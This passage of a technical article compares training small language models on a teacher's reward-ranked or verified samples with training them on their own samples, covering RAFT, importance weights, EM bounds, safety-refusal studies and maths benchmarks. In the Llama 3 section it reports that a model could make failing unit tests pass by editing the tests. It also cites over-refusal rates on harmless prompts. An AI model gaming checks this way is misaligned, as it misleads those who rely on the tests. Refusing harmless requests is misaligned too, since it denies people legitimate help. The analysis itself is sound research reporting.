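$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

In the three-answer example, A gets a weight of 0.02/0.2, or 0.1. The teacher writes A ten times as often as the student, and the weight cancels that exactly, so A contributes as much on average as it would in the student's own samples. Even when the correction works, it removes the extra influence A would have gained from the teacher's coverage. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that, in practice, when the ratio for a good answer is near zero, the gradient is too, so the model takes a long time to learn that answer.

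On long answers the weight also becomes unusable, as in the earlier example of a 0.9 ratio over 200 tokens, which gives about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. Yet the weights average exactly 1 over all the sampler's answers, so a few rare answers must have enormous weights to make up for the many near zero. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give the variance of the weight when token ratios are independent:

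$$\mathrm{Var} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \chi_t^2) - 1$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\chi_t^2$ is the average squared distance of the ratio at token $t$ from 1. If $\chi_t^2$ is 0.05 at every token, the variance over 200 tokens is about 17,000. A gradient estimated from a few thousand answers would depend almost entirely on whether the batch included one of the rare answers with a very large ratio.

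Practical algorithms use smaller corrections, such as the token-by-token ratios in PPO and GRPO. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, or GSPO, takes the geometric mean of the ratios, because otherwise, as *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, changes in a few tokens can make the weight of the whole answer fluctuate dramatically. Zhang and colleagues propose multiplying the ratios only up to the current token. For a 200-token answer with a ratio of 0.9 everywhere, the weights are:

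| Correction | Weight at token 1 | Weight at token 100 | Weight at token 200 | Exact on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | Yes |
| Up to the current token | 0.9 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | Yes |
| Current token only (PPO, GRPO) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| Geometric mean (GSPO) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |

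The two exact corrections give weights near zero for most or all of the answer. The other two keep the weights at a usable size because they leave out most of the difference between the models. According to *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), the error from using single-token ratios grows as the two policies diverge. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states that updates that use these ratios follow a substitute objective and can lower the true one.

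*VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improves these corrections for stale samples by reshaping the whole-answer weight with a smooth function that damps extreme values. With each batch of samples spread over eight updates, it averaged 70.0% on four maths benchmarks with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, against 59.1% for GSPO. But the samples came from older versions of the model being trained, rather than from a separate teacher. For good answers, the function squares the weight before damping large values, so a teacher's answer with a weight near zero would count for even less.

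### Imitation and expectation-maximisation

RAFT on teacher samples drops the weight, so every kept answer counts equally. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's best answers rather than following the gradient of its own reward. According to Le Roux and colleagues, imitating good answers is stable and fast, even for answers to which the student assigns low probability, but it keeps the student close to the data and limits how much it can improve before it needs new samples.

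Without importance weights, bad answers are harder to train on than good ones. An objective that lowers the probability of the teacher's wrong answers can keep improving without limit as those probabilities approach zero, and Le Roux and colleagues found that this eventually ruins the model. In on-policy training, an answer that has become improbable stops appearing in the samples, but in a saved teacher dataset it remains, and the model keeps training on it. Their method uses SFT for good answers and multiplies the update for each bad one by its importance weight, capped at 1. This weight shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes improbable. RAFT avoids the problem by discarding bad answers.

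Imitation still has a connection to the student's success rate, through expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method that alternates between estimating hidden data and fitting a model to it. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, apply this idea, which goes back to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997, to a method called ReST-EM. For a right-or-wrong reward and any distribution $q$ over correct answers, their derivation reduces to

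$$\log P_\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \ge -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the student's success rate. The E-step chooses the $q$ that maximizes this bound, which is the student's distribution restricted to correct answers. In practice, this means sampling answers from the student and discarding the incorrect ones. The M-step then fits the student to $q$ with SFT, which lowers the divergence and raises the bound.

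With self-generated samples, the floor starts exactly at the student's current success rate, so anything that raises the floor must also raise the success rate. For example, a student that solves a problem 40% of the time has a divergence of 0.92 from its own correct answers, and $e^{-0.92}$ is 0.40. If a teacher wrote the correct answers and the divergence is 21, the floor is $7 \times 10^{-10}$. Training might then reduce the divergence to 5 and raise the floor ten-million-fold to 0.7%, while the actual success rate fell from 40% to 10%. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) calls SFT a stable but loose lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the reference policy, and describes a method by Qin and Springenberg that tightens it with importance weights clipped between 0.2 and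 1.8.

Singh and colleagues interpret RAFT as EM on small batches, with an E-step that keeps the highest-reward answer to each prompt. ReST-EM samples for the whole training set before each M-step and restarts fine-tuning from the original model every time, to limit drift. EM's guarantee of improvement applies to self-training with exact steps. In practice, Singh and colleagues found diminishing gains after a couple of iterations, possibly because of overfitting to a small set of problems. A round of training on teacher samples keeps the M-step but takes $q$ from a different model, so it has no such guarantee. Imitating the human-dataset answers lowered Alpaca's reward.

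### RAFT against GRPO

Leaving out the weights and the wrong answers does little harm when the student trains on its own recent samples. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, plain RAFT scored 4.0 points below GRPO on the Qwen model and 2.5 points below it on the LLaMA model, while RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both.

Xiong and colleagues suspect that the weights did harm without clipping because ratios far from 1, though rare, make updates unstable. When the loss contains only good answers, unclipped weights also amplify their own growth, because a token that has become 1.5 times as probable gets a next update that is 1.5 times as strong, whereas clipping stops the update at a ratio of 1.2.

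RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, then slowed around iteration 100, and GRPO overtook it. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, had dropped quickly. A student with low entropy writes nearly the same solution every time, so the best of $K$ samples is barely better than the others and the compounding in the three-answer example stops. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept entropy steadier and improved performance later in training. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) built on RAFT++ and also raised the upper limit.

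GRPO's answers stay varied for longer because it also learns from wrong answers, but not all wrong answers are useful. Xiong and colleagues tested variants of REINFORCE on the LLaMA model and got the largest gain by removing prompts on which every sampled answer was wrong. With all-correct prompts also removed, REINFORCE scored 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on LLaMA, level with GRPO. GRPO removes both kinds of prompt automatically, because every answer to such a prompt scores the group's average.

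These experiments used importance weights to correct for small changes in the student after it generated the samples. They are good evidence that RAFT is a reasonable substitute for reinforcement learning on self-generated samples, but they did not test importance weights on a teacher's answers.

### Exposure mismatch

In distillation on text, the student trains on prefixes (the part of an answer already written) from the teacher, but when it generates an answer it has to continue its own. Reward ranking does not remove this mismatch. It would disappear if the student matched the teacher's best-of-$K$ distribution perfectly, but a smaller model rarely can.

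If the student has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher would not have written there, about 87% of its 200-token answers will contain at least one such token. After that token, the student continues from a prefix unlike those it trained on. It may have learned each step of the teacher's solutions without learning what to do after a wrong step of its own. Training on only the highest-scored answers probably gives it fewer examples of how to recover, because those answers are likely to contain fewer mistakes.

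A student's own best samples stay much closer to its usual answers than a teacher's samples do. Choosing the best of 32 student samples produces a KL divergence from the student of at most 2.50 nats over the whole answer. If the student typically assigns the teacher's tokens 0.9 times the probability the teacher does, the teacher's divergence from the student is about 21 nats over 200 tokens, before any selection.

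Token-level importance weights don't correct the mismatch between the teacher's prefixes and the student's own. Zhang and colleagues explain that the ratio for the current token adjusts for the choice made at that point, but not for how likely the student was to reach that point. The reward model's scores don't reveal the problem either, because they rate the teacher's finished text. Training the student on its own prefixes requires sampling from the student, as on-policy distillation does.

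## Aligning small models with a reward model and a larger model's answers

Training a student on a larger model's samples exposes it to a wider range of good answers, but also moves it further from its own way of writing. Dong and colleagues ran one experiment involving this tradeoff, with LLaMA-7B as the teacher and GPT-Neo-2.7B as the student.

### GPT-Neo trained on LLaMA's answers

The teacher started from the LLaMA-7B checkpoint already trained with SFT on the human-preferred answers in HH-RLHF. It then underwent RAFT with $K = 32$ and a sampling temperature of 0.85, and the student trained on the answers kept throughout that run. For comparison, Dong and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-Neo with RAFT on its own samples. The prompts were the 82,147 in HH-RLHF with at most 256 tokens. The three-billion-parameter reward model ranked the answers, and the test used 4,608 held-out prompts.

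The teacher's samples improved from round to round, so this student had a rising target, unlike one that trains on a frozen teacher's samples.

| Measure | GPT-Neo before training | After RAFT on LLaMA's samples | After RAFT on its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −1.23 | 0.739 | 0.210 |
| Perplexity | 6.875 | 6.625 | 6.468 |
| MSTTR-100 | 0.573 | 0.579 | 0.571 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
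| Distinct-2 | 0.237 | 0.229 | 0.221 |
| Unique-1 | 7,470 | 8,022 | 7,500 |
| Unique-2 | 102,374 | 116,049 | 104,760 |
| Average length | 135.1 | 161.5 | 153.5 |

Training on LLaMA's samples raised GPT-Neo's reward by 1.97, while training on GPT-Neo's own samples raised it by 1.44, or 73% as much. If the 0.53 difference were the same on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula would give a 63% chance that a person prefers the answer from the model trained on LLaMA's samples.

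Self-training did better on perplexity, which is the exponential of the average SFT loss per token. Perplexity was measured on about 6,000 human-preferred answers, and a lower value means that the model predicts them better. The self-trained student predicted them best, which is odd because it had never trained on such answers and the teacher had. One possible reason is that RAFT moved the teacher away from human writing. In LLaMA's own run with the same settings, its perplexity on these answers rose from 3.781 to 3.953. Dong and colleagues suggest that perplexity fell for both students because GPT-Neo had not gone through SFT and had little knowledge of this kind of dialogue.

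The teacher-trained student also beat the self-trained one on all five diversity measures, but the results are mixed compared with GPT-Neo before training. MSTTR-100, the average share of different words in each stretch of 100 words, barely changed, and longer answers hardly affect it. Distinct-1 and Distinct-2, which divide the number of different words or word pairs by the total, both fell. Unique-1 and Unique-2, which count the words and word pairs that occur only once in all the answers, both rose, but the answers were also 20% longer, which would raise these counts anyway.

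The rewards mean more next to the other scores that Dong and colleagues report from the same reward model:

| Source of the answers | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B before training | −1.23 |
| LLaMA-7B before any fine-tuning | −0.435 |
| Human-rejected answers in HH-RLHF | 0.156 |
| GPT-Neo after RAFT on its own samples | 0.210 |
| GPT-Neo after RAFT on LLaMA's samples | 0.739 |
| LLaMA-7B after SFT alone | 0.772 |
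| Human-preferred answers in HH-RLHF | 1.873 |
| LLaMA-7B after RAFT, $K = 32$, temperature 0.85 | 2.329 |

The self-trained student scored slightly higher than the answers that people had rejected. The teacher-trained student scored almost the same as LLaMA with SFT alone, and far below LLaMA after RAFT. It fell even further short of the answers it was imitating, each of which was the best of 32. At a temperature of 0.85, even the best of eight answers from LLaMA's starting checkpoint scored 2.91 on average.

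### What could explain the gap

Model size may not fully explain this result, because LLaMA had also gone through SFT on the preferred answers, while GPT-Neo had not. SFT alone raised LLaMA's average reward by 1.21, more than twice the gap between the two students. If GPT-Neo had gone through the same SFT first, its own samples might have been just as useful as LLaMA's.

The experiment also lacks a simpler baseline, GPT-Neo after plain SFT on the human-preferred answers. Those answers have an average reward of 1.873 and require no teacher or sampling. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much of the student's improvement came from LLaMA's ability and how much came from human-written data that reached the student through LLaMA.

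Dong and colleagues give $K$ and the temperature only for the teacher. If the self-trained student used a smaller $K$, it was at a disadvantage, though probably a minor one, because a larger $K$ added little in the LLaMA runs.

A bigger concern is that the same reward model chose the training answers and scored the students, so a student can gain reward by learning the reward model's errors. This could have raised both students' scores, but the teacher may have passed on more of these errors because it was already better at producing answers that this reward model scores highly.

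Human judgements of LLaMA give some reason to trust the 0.53 gap anyway. Dong and colleagues asked seven people to compare answers from pairs of LLaMA models on 100 prompts. The evaluators preferred the model trained with $K = 32$ on 40 prompts and the one trained with $K = 8$ on 24, and they judged 36 as ties. GPT-4 also favoured $K = 32$, by 48 to 37. These two models' average rewards differed by only 0.15, so people would probably notice a gap of 0.53. But neither people nor GPT-4 judged the GPT-Neo students, whose answers were much weaker than LLaMA's.

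The experiment used one teacher, one student and one dataset. It shows that a student with no earlier alignment training can do better when trained on reward-ranked samples from a larger model than on its own. It does not show how large the teacher has to be, or whether the advantage remains if the student has already had SFT.

### Llama 2: the 70B model's answers for every size

Meta used a larger model's samples on a much bigger scale the same year. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on best-of-$K$ answers selected using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta trained the reward models on public datasets and more than 1.4 million human comparisons it had collected.

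Only the 70B model generated samples for this stage. All the smaller models trained on its selected answers, which was meant to pass on some of its abilities. Touvron and colleagues left analysis of the effect to future work, so there is no 7B or 13B model trained on its own selected answers for comparison.

The results of the finished chat models don't settle the question either. Meta used only rejection sampling fine-tuning up to the fourth version, then added PPO. Because PPO trains each model on its own samples, the final small models learned from both their own samples and the larger model's. In a human evaluation with about 4,000 prompts, the 7B chat model beat MPT-7B-chat on 60% of prompts. This shows that the training method produced a competitive small model, but the two models also differed in pretraining and in their human-written data.

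Llama 2 suggests that training only on the latest model's samples can weaken some skills. At first, each new version trained only on answers from the version before it. Version 3, trained this way on version 2's samples, was worse than earlier versions at writing poems with rhyming lines, even though the models were improving overall. For later versions, Touvron and colleagues added the best-scored samples from all earlier rounds. They say this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but they give no figures, and they had found the regression by reading outputs rather than with a benchmark.

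The fix makes training more off-policy, since some of the answers now come from much older models. It worked because the older samples still contained something the latest ones had lost. The same risk presumably applies to the smaller models. If the 70B model's selected answers contain few good rhymes, every student trained on them has few to learn from.

### Refusals in small reasoning models

More recent comparisons are about safety, particularly in small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Training a model to reason can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and retraining it to refuse them can lower its accuracy on maths and science. This drop in accuracy is known as the safety tax. These studies mostly use a safety classifier that accepts or rejects each answer, so they test rejection sampling fine-tuning rather than RAFT's ranking by reward.

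In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had each student write its own safety data. They added an instruction to each harmful prompt, saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. The student wrote one answer to each prompt, and a classifier called Llama Guard 3 discarded the unsafe answers. The student then trained on the remaining answers with the instruction removed from the prompts. Harmless prompts went through the same process without the instruction. The classifier rejected only 4.84% of the answers to harmful prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest student, and 0.16% from Qwen3-8B.

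Lee and colleagues compared training on the student's own answers with training on two datasets written by larger teachers. SafeChain contains a teacher's reasoning and answers, and STAR-1 contains the 1,000 examples that a language-model judge rated highest. Their safety average combines the rates of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the rate of refusals on harmless prompts, so lower is better. For Qwen3-0.6B, it fell from 48.2% to 45.3% with SafeChain, 41.9% with STAR-1 and 29.7% with the student's own answers. Reasoning accuracy fell from 45.0% to 39.9%, 41.7% and 44.0% respectively.

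Across seven students with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, self-generated data gave the best safety average in six cases. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, where STAR-1 reached 13.6% and the student's own answers 19.1% (lower is safer), although STAR-1 left reasoning accuracy three points lower. Teacher-written data did not always harm reasoning, and on Qwen3-8B both datasets improved it by more than two points. But Lee and colleagues kept the published training settings for each rival method, so the comparisons differ in training settings as well as in who wrote the answers.

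Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, repeated the comparison with more of the training held constant. All students trained on prompts from SafeChain for three epochs, with the same learning rate and batch size, and updated all their weights. One version of each student learned from the teacher's answers in SafeChain, and another from its own answers, generated in the same way as in ThinkSafe. The figures are percentages:

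| Student | Harmful answers before | Harmful, teacher data | Harmful, own data | Refused harmless prompts, teacher data | Refused harmless prompts, own data | Reasoning before | Reasoning, teacher data | Reasoning, own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 | 46.7 | 19.0 | 2.5 | 14.8 | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 | 40.5 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 |
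| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 34.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 | 51.1 | 42.0 | 2.6 | 13.9 | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 | 34.4 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 |

Students trained on self-generated data gave harmful answers 17% of the time on average, against 41% with the teacher's data. They also refused harmless prompts more often, 9.9% of the time against 1.6%. On reasoning, self-generated data was better for three students and worse for two, with an average advantage of one point. Its main benefit in this comparison is therefore fewer harmful answers, partly because the students refused more often in general. Fu and colleagues also tested a form of on-policy distillation, which did better on average than both kinds of data on safety and reasoning.

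Lee and colleagues report that SafeChain's answers were generated by DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion parameters, but Fu and colleagues name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Both models are far larger than the students.

### How much is due to the refusal instruction

In both studies, the self-generated data came from a model that the researchers had told to refuse. SafeChain, as Lee and colleagues describe it, samples five answers to a prompt without that instruction, keeps the prompt only if all five are safe, and then picks one of them at random. When Lee and colleagues applied this procedure to Qwen3-8B's own answers, the model's safety average went from 19.6% to 21.3%, so self-generated answers also failed when selected this way. SafeChain's teacher-written answers gave 29.4%, and the student's answers with the refusal instruction gave 4.5%.

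On these figures, changing the model that wrote the training data improved the safety average by about 8 points, and adding the instruction and changing the filter added another 17. The split is rough because the SafeChain model had different training settings. Still, most of the apparent benefit of self-generated data here probably comes from the instruction.

The five-answer rule fails because it removes the prompts on which the student most needs training. If a student answers a prompt safely half the time, all five answers are safe with probability $0.5^5$, or 3%, so the trainer nearly always drops the prompt. Best-of-5 sampling would find at least one safe answer 97% of the time. RAFT would keep the prompt and train on the safe answer if the reward model ranked it first, so the poor result is not evidence against RAFT on self-generated samples.

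### Changing only the author of the answers

Few studies isolate the effect of the samples' source. Lee and colleagues did so in two smaller experiments, in which they gave the refusal instruction to every model that generated data.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on data from larger models in the same family and on the students' own data. They report the change in reasoning divided by the improvement in safety. For the Qwen student, this ratio was negative with every data source, which means that reasoning got worse as safety improved. For the DeepSeek student, data from an 8B teacher gave a positive ratio, and the student's own data gave a larger one. Bigger teachers in the same family thus had no consistent advantage. However, the ratio doesn't show how safe each student became, and a developer might accept some loss of reasoning for a much safer model.

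In the other experiment, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B each trained on data generated by the other. The DeepSeek model's average safety score improved by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 points when it trained on its own data in the main experiment, perhaps because Qwen3-1.7B was the safer model to begin with. But both models' reasoning scores fell, with Qwen3-1.7B losing 22.6 points. Because the two models are nearly the same size, the loss can't be due to a student being too small to learn from a much larger teacher.

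Lee and colleagues explain this with a formula for how far a set of acceptable answers lies from the student. Let $\pi_0$ be the student before safety training, $\alpha$ the probability that its answer passes the filter, and $\pi_0^+$ the distribution of its answers that pass. For any distribution $r$ over answers that pass,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log \alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, \pi_0^+)$$

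The first term depends only on how often the student passes the filter, so it is the same for every source of acceptable answers. The second term is zero only if the answers have the same distribution as the student's own accepted answers. A teacher of any size increases this term if it writes differently from the student. The refusal instruction also increases it, because a student writes differently when told to refuse.

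The added distance can be large. Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on its own safety data and 7.35 on STAR-1's, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to tokens was about 0.65 in its own text and 0.14 in the teacher's. Lee and colleagues add that a smaller divergence does not by itself guarantee a better student. The DeepSeek student that became safer when trained on Qwen's data is an example.

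An analysis by Fu and colleagues suggests why imitating unfamiliar text is an inefficient way to teach refusals. They compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen3-0.6B with and without a safety instruction on 500 harmful prompts. The probabilities differed most over the first ten tokens of an answer, where the model starts to comply or refuse, and the difference faded after about 30 tokens. SFT weights every token equally, so a student trained on another model's long refusal also learns that model's style from hundreds of tokens that have little to do with the decision to refuse.

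The students' different starting points may explain why these results seem to contradict the GPT-Neo experiment. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek students could already write a refusal when told to, so training only had to make it their default. Lee and colleagues warn that their method relies on safety knowledge from earlier training, which a base model may not have. GPT-Neo was a base model, and its average answer scored well below the answers that people had rejected, so it had much more to gain from training on a better model's answers.

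*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students that learned safety reasoning from different teachers reached different levels of safety, but the differences did not follow the teachers' size or capability. Students did lose more general ability when they learned from smaller, less capable teachers.

### Evidence from preference pairs

Other comparisons use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *More is Less* (2025) compares ways of building such pairs for safety training. Models trained on pairs of their own answers resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) better than models trained on pairs that included outside answers. Using a stronger model's answer as the chosen one was especially harmful to safety. Performance on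 general tasks differed little between the methods.

In the runs that paired outside answers with the model's own, the loss fell quickly but safety was poor. *More is Less* suggests that the models learned superficial differences between the answers instead of what made one of them safe. If the stronger model wrote every chosen answer and the student wrote every rejected one, the student can lower the loss by copying the stronger model's style. RAFT trains only on the kept answers, so the student has no such contrast to exploit. A stronger model's answers may therefore do less damage in RAFT than in DPO, although the student still imitates their style.

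Self-generated pairs also did better in *CroCo* (2026), which trains models in several languages. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings with preference data made from its own answers. With data from aya-3B, its gains reached at most 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the answers rather than to their quality. But aya-3B has about a third as many parameters as EuroLLM-9B, so weaker answers could also explain the difference, and we can't infer how well answers from a larger teacher would have worked.

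The type of task also seems to matter. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), preference data from the model's own samples worked better for maths and code, while data from other sources worked better for open-ended requests such as creative writing and personal recommendations. Mixing the two worked better than using the same number of answers from either source alone. The advantage of LLaMA's samples for GPT-Neo fits this pattern, since the HH-RLHF request for help getting a girlfriend to cook more is much closer to a personal recommendation than to a maths problem. However, RAFT uses no rejected answers, whereas preference data does include them.

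## Evidence from mathematics, code and agent tasks

In maths and programming, a verifier can replace the reward model, so the trainer keeps only solutions that pass, whichever model wrote them. Even after this filtering, a teacher's solutions may cover more problems than the student can solve, or use several methods where the student would use one. They may also be longer, or written in a style that is hard for the student to imitate. Most experiments change several of these things at once, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

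### PaLM 2 on competition maths

Singh and colleagues ran one of the first comparisons in 2023, as a side experiment to ReST-EM. They used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with 7,500 training questions and known final answers. The teacher was Google's PaLM 2-L and the student was the smaller PaLM 2-S. In each round of ReST-EM, the researchers sampled 32 solutions per question from the model at a temperature of 0.7 and kept at most 10 correct ones, so easy questions wouldn't dominate the dataset. PaLM 2-L produced correct solutions to about 5,000 of the questions.

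Singh and colleagues trained one version of PaLM 2-S on a single PaLM 2-L solution to each of these questions, and another on several solutions per question from PaLM 2-L's last round of ReST-EM. They compared both with students trained on human-written solutions or on PaLM 2-S's own samples. The scores appear only in a chart, but according to the text, a single teacher solution per question worked better than human-written solutions, even though the human set covered more questions. Several teacher solutions per question also worked better than self-training.

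The first result is fairly clean, because the human solutions taught the model less even though there was more human data. In a related test without a teacher, a model also learned more from its own solutions than from human ones, using the same 5,000 or so questions and one solution to each. Singh and colleagues suspect the reason is that model-written solutions are closer to what the model being trained would write. PaLM 2-L's solutions were apparently close enough to help PaLM 2-S, which belongs to the same family.

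The second result is harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues think the teacher's data won because PaLM 2-L had solved more questions than PaLM 2-S. If so, the teacher's solution to any given question may have been no better than the student's own. Training on only the questions that both models had solved would test this, but they report no such run. Their tests of dataset size give the explanation only weak support. When PaLM 2-L trained on its own solutions, 1,000 questions were enough for a large gain, and 4,000 gave a slightly lower score than 2,000. They attribute the drop to chance variation between training runs, which they lacked the resources to measure.

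In another of their tests, drawing new samples from the improved model worked slightly better than using a larger fixed dataset from the original one. PaLM 2-L scored 40.3% on MATH after one round with three times the usual number of solutions. With the usual number, it scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three.

### Pooling solutions from several models

A teacher can also help with questions that the student already solves, by showing other ways to solve them. Yuan et al. (2023) studied this on GSM8K, a grade-school maths benchmark, in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*.

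"Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models" first fine-tuned LLaMA and Llama 2 models of several sizes on the human solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training questions. Each model then generated 100 solutions to every question at a temperature of 0.7. Solutions with a wrong final answer or a calculation error were discarded, and only one was kept from any group that used the same list of equations. The original pretrained model was then fine-tuned on the human solutions plus the kept samples. RAFT would have kept a single solution per question, whereas this procedure keeps every distinct correct one.

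One question is how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. One sampled solution divides 12 by 60 to get $0.20 a minute, then multiplies by 50. Another calculates 12 × 50 / 60 in a single step. Both give $10, and both stay in the dataset because their equations differ.

Yuan and colleagues also pooled the samples of four models, the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA and Llama 2, and removed duplicates across the whole pool. A larger pool added samples from LLaMA-33B. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test questions in per cent:

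| Student | Human solutions only | Plus its own samples | Plus the four-model pool | Plus the pool with LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 52.1 | 51.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| LLaMA-65B | 59.3 | not run | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.2 | not run | 62.3 | 64.8 |

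GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score near 55% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Most of the differences between the last two columns are too small to distinguish from sampling noise, but LLaMA-7B's rise from 41.7% to 49.3% is much larger.

The pool outperformed LLaMA-7B's own samples with fewer examples, so the amount of text does not explain its advantage. The pooled dataset had 104,000 examples, while LLaMA-7B reached only 43.6% when trained on about 400,000 of its own correct samples, duplicates included. But the pool started from 400 samples per question, four times as many as LLaMA-7B drew by itself, and Yuan and colleagues did not test 400 samples from LLaMA-7B alone with duplicates removed. From 12 samples upwards, each doubling of the number of samples gave LLaMA-7B about a third more distinct solutions, reaching 5.25 per question at 100 samples. If that trend continued,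 400 samples would give about 9.3, compared with 12.84 in the pool. By this estimate, about half of the pool's extra variety could have come from drawing more samples.

Even so, LLaMA-7B would probably not have reached 49.3% by training on more of its own samples. It scored 41.6% with 12 samples per question and 41.7% with 100, although the number of distinct solutions more than doubled. The other models' solutions seem to have contained something its own lacked.

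The pool helped most when the other models were stronger than the student. Training on the pool added 7.6 points over training on the student's own samples for LLaMA-7B, the weakest of the four, and 0.6 points for Llama 2 13B, the strongest. Own samples had added a similar amount for all four students, between 4.8 and 6.1 points, so the difference is not just because better students have less to gain from extra data. No student trained on samples from a single stronger model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the other models' strength from the effect of mixing several of them.

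Students trained on the pool also produced more varied solutions. When only the most common of its 100 answers to each question is graded, LLaMA-7B scores 52.7% after training on its own samples and 61.8% after training on the pool.

### Why the 33B model was a poor teacher

Adding LLaMA-33B's samples to the pool made almost no difference to the smaller students because the samples added little variety. Of the model's 100 solutions to a typical question, 88.7 were correct, compared with 53.3 for LLaMA-7B, but they contained only 2.78 distinct solutions per question, about half as many as the smaller models produced. LLaMA-33B was the only source of 6.5% of the solutions in the larger pool, while each of the four smaller models was the only source of about 15%.

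Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The 33B model had already been trained on human solutions to the same questions and had largely memorised them. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased its distinct solutions to 4.77 per question, still fewer than the smaller models produced at 0.7. They acknowledge that other settings might have worked better, but sampling from the 33B model was too slow for them to search properly.

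The 33B model's results show that a teacher's preparation matters, but not that large models make poor teachers in general. PaLM 2-L generated its first solutions from worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning on human solutions to the training questions. Self-training on MATH raised its score by 6.34 points, compared with 5.94 for the smaller PaLM 2 model, so the larger model was not a worse source of samples. LLaMA-33B gained nothing from its own samples on GSM8K, but MATH is also much harder than GSM8K, which leaves more room for improvement.

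The smaller models' samples raised LLaMA-33B's score from 54.6% to 56.5%. A student can therefore learn from weaker models if they solve problems in ways it doesn't, though the gain is only slightly larger than the standard error. The same samples did not help the 65B and 70B models.

### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1

By 2024, companies were using verified samples on a far larger scale. Meta found that its 8B and 70B Llama 3 models improved significantly at coding when trained on data from a larger, more capable model. Early attempts to train the 405B model on its own output did not help and could make it worse. Meta gave no scores for either finding and did not compare the larger model's data with the smaller models' own samples.

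The 405B result makes sense if those early samples were unfiltered. A model already matches the distribution of its own unfiltered samples, so on average it has nothing to learn from them, and random errors in a finite sample can make it worse. A larger model's samples give a small student a different target even without a filter. A model with no stronger teacher needs another source of new information, such as a verifier.

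Meta had Llama 3 write solutions to a wide range of programming problems, then checked them with a parser and a linter and by running unit tests. If a solution failed, Meta gave the model the error message and had it try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision, and the process produced around a million coding dialogues. The model also wrote the unit tests and could respond to a failure by changing the test instead of the code, so passing was weaker evidence of correctness than matching a known final answer.

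DeepSeek published the best-known comparison in 2025, along with its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It built a dataset of about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems. An intermediate version of the model wrote several answers to each of these problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. The other examples covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on this data, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

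To find out whether a small model could do as well by itself, DeepSeek also took a 32B Qwen base model and trained it by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The figures are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt:

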